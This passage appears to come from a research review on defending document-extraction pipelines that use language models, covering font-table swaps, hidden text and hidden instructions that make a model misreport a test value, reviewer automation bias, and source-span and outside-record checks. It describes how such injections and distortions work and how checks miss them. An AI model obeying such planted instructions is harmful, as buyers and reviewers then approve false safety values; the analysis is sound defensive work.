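When a check finds a difference, the right response depends on how often legitimate files contain one of the same kind. Blocking is reasonable for constructs that suppliers rarely need. Even then, an absolute ban on the PDF feature that replaces one word with another would reject some documents prepared for blind readers, because the feature exists for accessibility.

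Correction lets work continue, because the model receives the text a person sees on the page and the reviewer gets an accurate record. However, the buyer may never learn that a supplier tried to cheat unless the pipeline also logs the difference between the extracted text and the page. Correction also requires a single correct reading, which the contract with the floating "not" does not have.

Flagging leaves the decision to a person, who needs to know what to look for. Prism's checking mode labels each difference as hidden content, missing content, a changed format or a changed order. A specific message such as "The page shows 12 and the extractor returned 21" is much more useful than a general warning about the file. Reviewing flags takes time, and when crafted documents are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are false alarms.

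### Converting every page to an image

Common advice is to avoid the comparison by discarding the extracted text and giving the model images of the pages. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against differences between text and page, provided the service does it every time. A swapped font table has no effect on a model that receives only an image of the printed 12, and text beyond the edge of the page doesn't appear in the image.

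The advice is sound for hidden text, but a program can sometimes detect faint text that a person cannot. The OCR software in *PhantomLint* could read almost-white letters on a white page, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to bring its results closer to what a person would see. Models that read images might also detect some very faint or tiny text.

Images also cost far more to process than extracted text, which may be why Gemini's web chat stopped resisting Liu and Ming's attacks in the 120-page file. All the overrides and hidden-text attacks succeeded in that file, as did seven of the other 11. An organisation that runs its own pipeline can use images for every file, but a chat service's customer depends on the vendor's choice.

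Image readers also make mistakes. The DAISY Consortium ran several conversion tools on the Canadian report and checked the differences against the printed pages. The table shows some of the errors that tools based on language models introduced.

| Tool | Printed text | Tool's version | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR | Portapique (a place) | Portuguese | All 5 runs |
| Marker | denturist | dentist | All 7 runs |
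| Equalify Reflow | Highway 4 | Highway 2 | 1 of 5 runs |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | Mae (a surname) | Mac | The run with the original prompt |

PaddleOCR dropped digits, turning "11:30" into ":30". ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program with no language model, did not reword anything. Its few errors were mostly missing accents.

These errors were rare. After the consortium told Gemini to copy the text exactly, it made at most two changes per run in about 70,000 words. But most of the errors in the table look plausible, and a format check would accept either Highway 2 or Highway 4. The consortium also left tables out of its comparison, so its figures are weak evidence of how accurately these tools would copy a table of test results.

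*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) suggests that the knowledge of language that helps a model read well may also lead it to silently rewrite imperfect text. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, this knowledge can become a liability on badly degraded pages. The study adds that many benchmarks consist mainly of clean, modern documents, so a high score may not predict accuracy on a faint scan of an old certificate. Instructing the model to copy exactly reduces the problem, and traditional OCR could catch some of the remaining errors because it tends to make different mistakes.

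An instruction printed on a page is still there after the page is converted to an image, and models can follow it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites earlier attacks that planted instructions in images to steer assistants and agents. Its experiment keeps the document and the instruction the same and changes only whether the model receives text or an image. The paper describes the protection that images provide as conditional. Prism has a similar weakness because it uses a model to read the order of text from images, and Li acknowledges that visible text could try to influence that reading.

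### False statements printed on the page

Neither comparison nor conversion to images can catch a false statement printed visibly on the page. If the supplier prints "A retest gave 21 kN and replaces the earlier result" in ordinary black type, the sentence appears both on the page and in the extracted text. In Liu and Ming's terms, the extracted text is both sound and complete. Even a perfect check would pass the certificate, because it tests only whether the extracted text matches the page.

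The same applies to a forged certificate that prints only 21 kN. Comparing the views still makes fraud riskier, because a supplier who can no longer hide the remark has to print it where an engineer might read it and call the laboratory.

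## Whether reviewers notice distorted values

When automatic checks miss a wrong value, the reviewer who approves the record is the last person who can catch it. The *detection rate* is the share of distorted values that reviewers flag or correct. No published experiment appears to have measured it directly, by running crafted documents through an extraction pipeline and counting how many of the resulting errors reviewers caught.

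The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from medicine. When researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, the doctors often accepted it. However, people who checked a model's data extraction did at least as well as people who extracted the data by hand.

### What injection experiments assume about reviewers

Experiments on prompt injection usually make assumptions about how reviewers will behave. Keuper assumes a "careless" reviewer who hands the paper to a public chatbot. Guo and colleagues assume that graders would easily notice an injected line in black type and would not see one in white, but they did not test this on graders. *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of attacks on peer review, recruited experienced researchers, but only to find out what they would ask a model to do with a paper. The researchers supplied four prompts, ranging from 130 words to more than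 1,000.

*LLM Whisperer* (2024) comes closer to a direct test. The attack replaces words in a user's prompt with synonyms so that the model's answer makes a chosen brand more noticeable. In a user study about shopping, participants saw either the original prompts and answers or the altered ones. The altered answers pushed people towards the brand without looking suspicious. But a shopping recommendation has no correct value that participants could check it against, so the study is weak evidence about whether people would notice a wrong number on a certificate.

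Human reviewers did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), which concerns agents that operate a computer and save rules for later tasks. Automatic filters stopped 47 of the researchers' 60 attempts to plant a harmful rule, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13. One of those 13 was a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The result is encouraging, but with only 13 cases, the true detection rate could still be about 75%. The reviewers also read the planted text, which sounded dangerous, whereas a purchasing clerk who approves the record for the steel bracket sees only the number 21, which looks as harmless as 12.

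The model may give the clerk no other hint. In *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer*, the security company Forcepoint describes planting text in emails to mislead a program that summarises them. It reports that the summaries did not mention the planted notice to the summariser or indicate that the email contained two conflicting versions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Science Report 5*, studied injections aimed at models that grade written work. Even the models that resisted almost never mentioned the attempt. Reviewers therefore cannot assume that a document is free of injections because the model gave no warning.

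### Trials of checked data extraction

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a medical question, so someone must copy the figures from each study into a table. This task is much like copying a failure load from a certificate. Researchers have tested whether a person checking a model's work can do it as well as a person working alone.

The largest test, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), ran within six reviews already under way. It compared extraction by a version of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction and verification done entirely by people. Assessors who did not know which method had produced a value then judged the results, which covered 9,341 values from 63 studies.

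| Result | Model with human check | Human only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct values | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect values | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that adding a model need not make the final record worse, even with models that are now old. The checked method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

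It does not reveal how many of the model's errors the reviewers caught. Suppose the model gets a share *e* of the values wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors without adding any. The share still wrong after review is

*r* = *e*(1 − *d*)

In the trial, 9% of values were still wrong after review (*r* = 9%). If the model had made errors in 20% of values, the reviewers would have caught 55% of them. If it had made errors in only 10%, they would have caught just 10%. An accurate final record can come from a careful reviewer or from a model that made few mistakes, but only a careful reviewer protects against a crafted document.

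Smaller studies also found better results when people checked a model's extraction than when they extracted data by hand. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), research coordinators extracted details from clinical trial protocols faster and more accurately with a model's help. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also reports better results, but from only two participants, who each extracted data from five studies by hand and checked the model's extraction from another five.

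In another pilot, reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), medical researchers each handled 90 publications, doing half of the work with a model and half without. They said that the model's results had mistakes and needed verification, but helped them find the relevant information in the paper quickly. This suggests that checking can work because people who use an answer to find the right passage end up reading the source. They may never do so if they use the answer to decide whether the source is worth opening.

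### Review that found plausible errors

Reviewers who read the source can catch errors that look reasonable. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records with the full record available. One model-written summary attributed a doctor's decision to increase a diabetes drug to worsening disease. The rater saw from the record that the doctor had increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and that the relevant blood test had not yet been done. The false explanation made medical sense, so medical knowledge alone would not have exposed it.

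Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* similarly compared summaries with the original notes. They found two misreported examinations, including a negative result given as positive, and 11 invented plans for follow-up appointments. Both studies show that people can catch such errors, but the errors were not planted, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

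*For the record*, a review of research on voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, reviewers repaired about seven out of eight faulty ones. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find. Gartlehner and colleagues also found that missing data were the most common error, whether or not people had used a model. An attacker who suppresses a failed test therefore exploits a weakness that reviewers have even when they work without a model.

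### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers who insert errors themselves know how many there are to find. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

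Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases and only the three wrong recommendations lowered them, the loss on those three cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the optional advice.

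Part of this gap may come from missing the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received, rather than from the harm of wrong advice. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, addresses this by comparing advised with unaided work. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy below their unaided baseline.

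*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

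| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Every radiologist had the image available, just as a reviewer may have the certificate open, so access to the evidence does not guarantee a correct decision. But reading a mammogram takes judgement, and a doctor who is unsure may reasonably defer to a system that has been right so far. A clerk needs no such judgement to see that a printed 12 is not 21, and would probably do much better than these radiologists if they looked at the right line of the certificate.

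Doctors also miss errors when checking drafts, which takes less judgement than making a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary-care doctors to review a model's draft replies to patients, some of which contained mistakes. According to Epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The sample was small, as 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies about 20 doctors in all.

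Evidence from real clinics is less worrying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the model's drafts. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, the live trials also found low use, and clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. These professionals evidently do not approve everything a model writes, but an edit can shorten a message or change its tone without correcting a fact. A doctor can also ignore a draft and write a new reply, whereas a clerk who ignores an extracted value has to find it some other way.

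*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tested whether a program could distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. The program did little better than chance, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the assessments. This counts against the idea that people always copy a model, but the comparison does not measure how many wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

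### Why people accept a wrong value

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The term describes the behaviour in these experiments but does not explain it. A reviewer may trust the system, adjust too little from its answer, mistake a believable answer for a verified one, or run out of time.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to be drawn towards a number or judgement seen before forming one's own. Traditional systematic reviews guard against it by having two people extract each study separately. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps only part of this arrangement. Neither reviewer sees the other's entries, but both see the value the model has already filled in. The software marks a field as agreed if both reviewers accept the model's value, and a third person settles disagreements. If both reviewers accept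 a wrong value, the third person therefore has no disagreement to settle.

A second reviewer adds less protection here than if the two reviewers erred independently. If each misses a wrong value 30% of the time, independent reviewers would both miss it 9% of the time. But if the pre-filled value misleads both in the same way, they tend to miss the same errors, and the joint rate can approach 30%. The size of this effect is unknown, because Kosuri and colleagues tested how accurately models extract data on their platform, not how often its reviewers correct them.

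The mammogram experiment does not show whether radiologists deferred to the AI because they trusted it or because its suggested category influenced what they saw in the image (anchoring). Telling reviewers in an extraction pipeline to trust the model less would therefore not necessarily stop a number already in the field from influencing them.

There is better evidence that people rely on plausibility instead of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, and found that some who missed a defect had made only generic checks, some had never produced evidence that could have revealed it, and some had the evidence but misread it.

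A clerk could fail in any of these ways. They might confirm that 21 kN is a sensible load with the right unit, open the certificate but check only the supplier's name and date, or see the printed 12 and assume it belongs to another test. Opening the document would help only if the clerk looked at the right number and understood it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 users accepted plausible results without thorough checks and realised this only when they looked back. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how carefully they check.

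*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) suggests that polish can also make text more credible. In the study, 69 people with knowledge of machine learning rated summaries of research papers. They could not reliably tell which summaries a model had written or edited, although they felt confident in their judgments. They rated human summaries edited by a model as the most trustworthy and summaries written entirely by a model as the least. The study did not measure whether readers found errors. The effect of polish would matter for a pipeline that writes summaries but hardly at all for one that returns a number.

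Time pressure is an obvious explanation, but these trials cannot confirm it. The physicians in Pakistan all had 75 minutes, about 12 minutes per case, so there was no group with more time for comparison. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, suggests that increasing mental demands may worsen decisions, but a single time limit cannot show how much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. That fits the idea that effort matters, though people may also be less certain of the right answer when it is harder to check.

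*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how many planted errors an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught in drafts when it could look up a fixed number of facts. It caught none without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The result is not direct evidence about people, who may search differently, but a human reviewer with time for one check also has to decide which value to verify.

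### Whether expertise, warnings or incentives help

Experience helped the radiologists. When given a wrong suggestion, the very experienced ones still rated fewer than half of mammograms correctly (45.5%), but the inexperienced managed only 19.8%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

An engineer's experience might help less against a false value chosen to look plausible. An engineer would notice a bracket listed as holding 2,100 kN, but 21 kN is an ordinary figure for the part. The engineer would have to check the certificate to find that error, and the clerk could do that just as easily.

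The physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour general course in AI that included critical evaluation of a model's output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training reduced this effect.

Specific warnings have produced a measurable benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them wrong. Some physicians saw the recommendations alone. Others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to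 13.9). Since they saw all the warnings together, the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the improvement.

A traffic light of this kind could mislead the reviewer of an extraction pipeline, because it depends on other models recognising that the answer is wrong. If they receive the same faulty text as the first model, they will probably accept it, as all three models did in Li's controlled test, and the light will be green. The rating models would need to see an image of the page for their agreement to be good evidence that the answer is correct.

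An explanation from the model may not help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A model that received 21 kN from the extractor could give a coherent reason for reporting it.

The effect of incentives on human reviewers is largely unknown, since none of the experiments with doctors or programmers appears to have varied what participants stood to gain or lose. *Counting the Bandages* told its AI reviewer that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. The reviewer checked more when it was told to expect more errors, but this was a model responding to numbers in its prompt. A company clerk often bears the burden of each check immediately, while the harm from a weak bracket falls on somebody else much later.

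### How planted distortions differ from ordinary errors

Many of these studies used a model's accidental errors, which tend to be more common for some items than others. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted 94.8% of 1,873 items correctly from ten medical trials, but only 78% of the items describing patients at the start of a trial. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of extracted values were completely false, and false values were more common when the source paper did not contain the requested information.

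Kosuri and colleagues also examined 1,003 disagreements between models and published reference data and found that about 30% were model errors. In 138 of these, the model had left out a row or reported a value as missing when the paper gave it. In another 160, it had taken a value from the wrong treatment group, time point or similar context. An experienced reviewer can learn these patterns and spend more time on crowded tables.

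An attacker can target values that the model rarely gets wrong on its own. In the industrial experiment by Watson and colleagues, the average success rate of attacks varied fairly little between tasks, from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for inspection reports and product records. A supplier can therefore make the model misreport a prominent, clearly printed failure load, and a reviewer may not check it because the model nearly always copies such values correctly.

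Planted errors also favour someone, whereas accidental errors go in both directions. If a pipeline mistakenly records 12 kN for a bracket that held 21 kN, the purchasing system rejects a good part and the supplier complains. If it records 21 kN for a bracket that failed at 12 kN, the supplier has no reason to say anything. Complaints therefore expose some accidental errors, but the person who would notice a planted error first benefits from it.

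A believable value also gives the reviewer fewer clues about where to look. With a single lookup, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* chose the faulty line in 32% of cases, compared with 15% expected by chance, so something about the errors evidently helped it find them. An attacker who chooses a normal-looking value could remove much of that advantage, so a detection rate measured with conspicuous errors would be too high for such attacks.

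A suppressed value can look exactly like one the document never gave. In Li's controlled test, the pump question asked for the maximum safe pressure and told the model to reply "not stated" if the manual did not give one. Without the footer, "not stated" was the correct answer to the text the model received. Many real manuals leave out a requested figure, and models also overlook figures by accident, so a reviewer who reads "not stated" has little reason to suspect an attack.

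Most of these advantages disappear when the reviewer looks at the page. The table compares what Li's documents display with the answers models gave from the faulty text, except in the liability row, which shows the extracted text itself.

| Subject | Page | Distorted version | What a reviewer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security certification | None | SOC 2 Type II | Read the whole report to confirm its absence |
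| Maximum pressure | 80 psi | Not stated | Find the footer |
| Amount due | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | Look at the total |
| Liability | Contractor indemnifies Client | Client indemnifies Contractor | Read one line |
| Data transfer | Authorized | Unauthorized | Read one word |

The last three checks take seconds. Unless the record identifies the passage behind the answer, the invented certification and the missing pressure limit take longer to check, because the reviewer has to search without knowing where to look.

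The chance of catching a planted value depends on two separate probabilities. Let *o* be the chance that the reviewer looks at the relevant part of the page, and *c* the chance that a reviewer who looks there recognises the error. The detection rate is then

*D* = *o* × *c*

For the mammograms, *o* was close to 1 because the task was to read the image, so detection depended mainly on *c*. For a swapped number on a certificate, detection depends mainly on *o*, because almost anyone who compares 21 with the printed 12 will see the problem. If *c* is 95%, reviewers who check that line in one record in ten will catch 9.5% of such errors, and reviewers who check it in nine in ten will catch 85.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why nobody can simply apply the radiologists' results to a purchasing department.

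Looking at the page protects much less against a false claim printed visibly on it, such as the remark about a retest. A clerk who finds that remark has done the check properly, yet now has a reason to approve the false value.

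## Tracing each value back to its source

*Source verification* means checking an extracted value against the original document or an independent record. Much of the work is finding the right place to look. A clerk who reads the right line of a certificate will almost always notice if the printed value is 12 and the recorded value is 21. The pipeline can help the clerk find that line by storing a *source span* with each value, which is the passage, cell or page region that supports it.

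### The procedure in five steps

Suppose the supplier has altered the certificate's font table, so that the page shows 12 kN and the extractor returns 21 kN.

1. The pipeline records a source span with every value. The record for the load now holds 21 kN, the quotation "Failure load: 21 kN", a page number and a position on the page.
2. A program confirms that the quotation exists in the document and contains the value. It searches the extractor's text, finds "Failure load: 21 kN" and passes the record.
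3. The review screen shows an image of that part of the rendered page, with an outline around the span. Inside the outline are the printed words "Failure load: 12 kN".
4. The reviewer reads the value in the image and compares it with the record. The clerk sees 12 on the page and 21 in the record, and rejects the value.
5. If the value is high-stakes, someone also compares it with a record the supplier does not control. The test laboratory's own files give 12 kN.

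The altered value passes step 2 because the program searches the same faulty text that the model received. A pipeline that stopped there would mark 21 kN as verified.

The table shows how the checks perform against other versions of the certificate, assuming that the reviewer looks only at the span and that the laboratory's files are complete.

| What the supplier did | Quotation check on the extractor's text | Reviewer reads the span on the page | Independent record |
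|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the font table | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hid a false remark about a retest | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hid an instruction to report 21 kN | Depends on the quotation | Stops it | Stops it |
| Stored the table's cells in a misleading order | Misses it | Stops it if the row label is in view | Stops it |
| Put a temperature limit in a footer that the extractor skips | Has no quotation to check | Has no span to show | Stops it if the files give the limit |
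| Printed a false remark about a retest | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| Printed a false load | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

When the hidden instruction leads the model to report 21 kN, whether the quotation check catches the error depends on the text the model quotes as evidence. If the model quotes the true line, the program rejects the quotation because it contains 12, not 21. If the model invents a line, the program won't find it in the document. The check misses the error only if the model quotes the hidden instruction itself, in which case the reviewer sees an outline around blank paper.

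### Finding the passage behind a value

The simplest way to get a span is to ask the model which passage it used. The model generates this reply too, so it can be wrong even when the value is right. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to list the sentences behind their answers, then repeated each question with only those sentences as the document. GPT-4o gave its original answer again in 74% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Newer models may cite better, but a pipeline's owner should test this.

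The BLIP system finds the source of an answer by testing passages on the model. Let *L*(*T*, *Q*) be the model's answer to question *Q* about text *T*. A passage *P* from that text counts as evidence if *L*(*P*, *Q*) means the same as *L*(*T*, *Q*), and it is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer. In the simplest version, it adds blocks in that order until the model repeats its original answer, then deletes sentences as long as the answer stays the same.

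On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, the recommended version of BLIP reduced the text to 3.3% of its length in about eight seconds. Deleting one sentence at a time from the whole paper would have taken over two hours. BLIP's search cost about 1.3 times as much as the original question, so a pipeline that used it for every value would more than double its spending on the model.

A passage found this way always reproduces the answer but may not support it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the year an article appeared, and the passage is an entry in the article's reference list that happens to contain the same year. BLIP can search for further passages, but the user must decide whether any of them is good evidence. If the model's answer is wrong, the passage can only show where the error came from.

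Lin and colleagues did not test BLIP on crafted documents. But its definition implies that if a hidden instruction in the certificate caused the answer 21 kN, the smallest passage would probably be the instruction itself, because the model would repeat 21 kN without the rest of the page. This would be very useful to a reviewer, who would see an instruction to the model instead of a test result.

BLIP would do worse if the document included a printed remark that a retest gave 21 kN. The model can answer 21 kN from the remark alone, so BLIP would delete the row with the original 12 kN as unnecessary. Searching for the shortest sufficient passage removes contradicting evidence by design. If the answer is "not stated", the model would give the same answer to a blank page, so the shortest sufficient passage is empty.

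In a study of BLIP's usefulness, eight people judged answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search, and thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without a helpful passage, they searched by keyword and skimmed about 18 matches to find the relevant text.

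These ratings are good evidence that people like short passages, but they do not measure error detection. A participant given "Failure load: 21 kN" from the altered certificate could reasonably have rated it 5. Lin and colleagues also report that BLIP reduces human review effort to between 3% and 12% of the document, but they calculated this from passage length and did not time anyone.

### Confirming that the quotation exists

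The quotation check is easy to run and stops invented evidence. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* while building a dataset about 111 research papers. A language model drafted each record, and every graded judgement about a paper, such as whether its data came from real software, needed a word-for-word quotation. All 332 judgements have one.

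The researchers also checked 31 of the records field by field and found errors in 19 of the 372 fields (5.1%). All 19 errors were in the field that recorded whether people or AI had written a dataset's code. The software had filled in "mixed" by default, although the papers described 15 of the datasets as human-written and four as AI-generated. The quotation rule covered only some fields, and probably not this one.

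These errors had also survived an earlier round of checking, in which the researchers looked for conflicts in the records and three of them judged each conflict. A default value that looks reasonable causes no conflict, so the researchers had to check every field to find these errors. The 5.1% error rate comes from one pipeline run on unattacked papers, and it provides little evidence about crafted documents. But the result shows that a dataset can have a quotation for every judgement and still contain errors in 19 of its 31 records.

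A real quotation can also be about the wrong item. In another record, the values came from a sentence about a different dataset. The same error on a certificate would be to quote a genuine "21 kN" from another bracket's row. A program would easily confirm that the quotation appears in the certificate. Nong and colleagues therefore claim only that quotations let readers see what a judgement is based on, not that another reader would agree with it.

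If the program requires quotations to match the source exactly, it rejects some accurate ones, because extraction moves line breaks and adds hyphens. A developer might therefore accept any passage that is similar enough. A common way to measure similarity is to convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how closely the two lists agree. Patil (2026) tested this in *RAGShield* on passages about tax and benefits. Changing a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match. Across 174 such changes, the two embedding models caught none at the looser thresholds and at most three at the strictest.

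Patil explains this with a bound. If the passage has *n* tokens and the altered number takes up *t* of them, the embedding moves by at most

(*t* / *n*) × *B*

where *B* is the largest change in the representation of any one token. The size of the change in dollars does not appear in the formula. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay fixed, although in such models they also depend on the surrounding text, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. Either way, a check based on similarity could accept "Failure load: 21 kN" as a match for "Failure load: 12 kN". The program should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks but require every digit, decimal point, unit and "not" to match exactly.

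If the program searches the extractor's output, a value taken from hidden text still passes an exact-match check. Searching text recovered from an image of the page, as in the automatic comparison of text and page, would prevent this but introduce OCR errors.

### Reading the value on the page

Step 3 works only if the clerk sees the page as an image and reads the digits on it. If the review screen printed the quotation as text beside the value, the clerk would compare 21 with 21. Searching the PDF for "21" would not help either, because the viewer's search also relies on the altered font table and would match the printed 12.

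Kosuri and colleagues link each value on their EviStreams platform to its quotation and to the page in the original PDF. Any pipeline that does this has to keep each passage's position from the moment of extraction. If the area outlined on the page contains nothing readable, the pipeline should count that as a failed check. Displaying the quotation there instead would hide the best sign of an attack.

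The image has to include enough of the page to identify the value. In the certificate with the misleading cell order, the number 21 is on the page, next to "design load". A tight crop around the number would look correct, but a crop of the whole row would show the mistake. The image also needs to include column headings such as "$ thousands" for the same reason.

A highlight can also make a reviewer less likely to see contradicting text. Suppose the results table on page 1 lists a load of 12 kN, and a remark on page 3 gives a retest result of 21 kN. The screen opens at page 3 with the remark highlighted. The clerk confirms the figure and moves on without seeing page 1. A clerk looking for the load unaided would probably have started with the table.

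One remedy is to show every failure load in the document, not only the one used for the answer. Another is to require the value to come from a particular place, such as the laboratory's signed results table. A program can then reject a span on page 3 because of its position, regardless of its wording. In EviStreams, such rules can go in each field's definition. One example is an instruction to return the number of patients analysed, not the number enrolled.

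Kosuri and colleagues measured how much these definitions affect accuracy. On one difficult form about diagnostic tests, removing the hints, rules and examples lowered Claude's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.25. Across the other forms and models, full definitions raised the score by only 0.02 on average. The rules seem to matter most where a document contains several plausible answers, which is also where a false retest remark is harmful. None of the test documents was crafted to mislead the model, so the result does not show that a model would still follow its rule if a document included a reason to break it.

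### Values with no span

When a paper omits a fact, there is no passage to quote as evidence. Nong and colleagues met this problem in ordinary papers, where it affected some of their main findings. They report that 49 of 90 datasets had no measures to address overlap between training and test data, and that 25 of 93 had no availability statement. They exempted these entries from the quotation rule and searched the full text of each paper instead.

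A pipeline could run a text search whenever a model reports "not stated", but the search should cover text recovered from the page images. If the extractor skipped a footer containing a temperature limit, searching its output for "temperature" would find nothing and seem to confirm that the document gives no limit. Without text from the page images, a person has to look in the places where such limits usually appear, including headers, footers and notes under tables.

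Omissions from a list are harder to notice because every remaining result can have an accurate span. The reviewer has to start from the page, count the printed rows, and compare the total with the number of entries in the record.

The way EviStreams extracts tables could make tracing values easier. It first extracts the columns that name each row, such as a drug and its dose, and then fills in one row at a time. Kosuri and colleagues designed this to keep rows and columns aligned, but it also produces a list of row names that a reviewer could compare with the printed table before checking any numbers.

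### Checking against an outside record

Checks within the document can't detect a false remark or load printed in ordinary type, so the manufacturer has to ask the laboratory that ran the test whether the entry is correct. The clerk should take the contact details from an existing account or the laboratory's website, because a telephone number printed on a forged certificate may belong to the forger.

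RAGShield automates a weaker version of this check for government documents. It uses fixed text patterns to find each amount, works out what the amount refers to, and looks for the same item in other documents. It treats the amount as verified if at least two other sources cover the item and more than 80% of the entries agree. It marks the amount as suspicious if at least one source contradicts it and none agrees. A separate component flags amounts that change outside the government's usual update schedule.

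Patil generated 430 attacks by altering numbers from real US tax publications, and reports that RAGShield detected all of them, while methods based on embeddings missed 79% to 90%. Patil created both the attacks and the detector, so the perfect score may not hold for other documents and attacks. Tax allowances also suit the method, because several official publications repeat the same figure. But the failure load of one batch of brackets may appear on only one certificate, and RAGShield's rules would then return "unverified".

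The sources also have to be independent, but RAGShield builds its list of known amounts from the same collection it protects. At the manufacturer, such a collection might contain the supplier's brochure, quotation and test certificate, which could all list 21 kN because the same supplier wrote them. The manufacturer's own product database would not be independent either if the pipeline had filled it from an earlier crafted certificate.

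A digital signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. Patil makes this point about an insider who alters a number and then signs the document with a valid key. If the supplier signs its own certificate, the signature gives no protection against a dishonest supplier. A signature from the laboratory is much more useful, because any later change by the supplier, including one to the font table, would invalidate it.

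Outside checks take staff time and can delay an order by days while the buyer waits for the laboratory to reply. A buyer would normally reserve them for values where an error could injure someone or cause a large loss, such as the failure load of a load-bearing bracket.

### Asking a model to do the checking

Because human checking is slow, an organisation might ask a second model to compare the record with the document. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, tried this in autumn 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher had already extracted data from ten documents on health and town planning into a spreadsheet. The team added deliberate errors to it and asked the model to compare it carefully with the sources.

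| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---:|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Cells with swapped contents | 0 of 40 |
| Random sentence | 1 of 4 |

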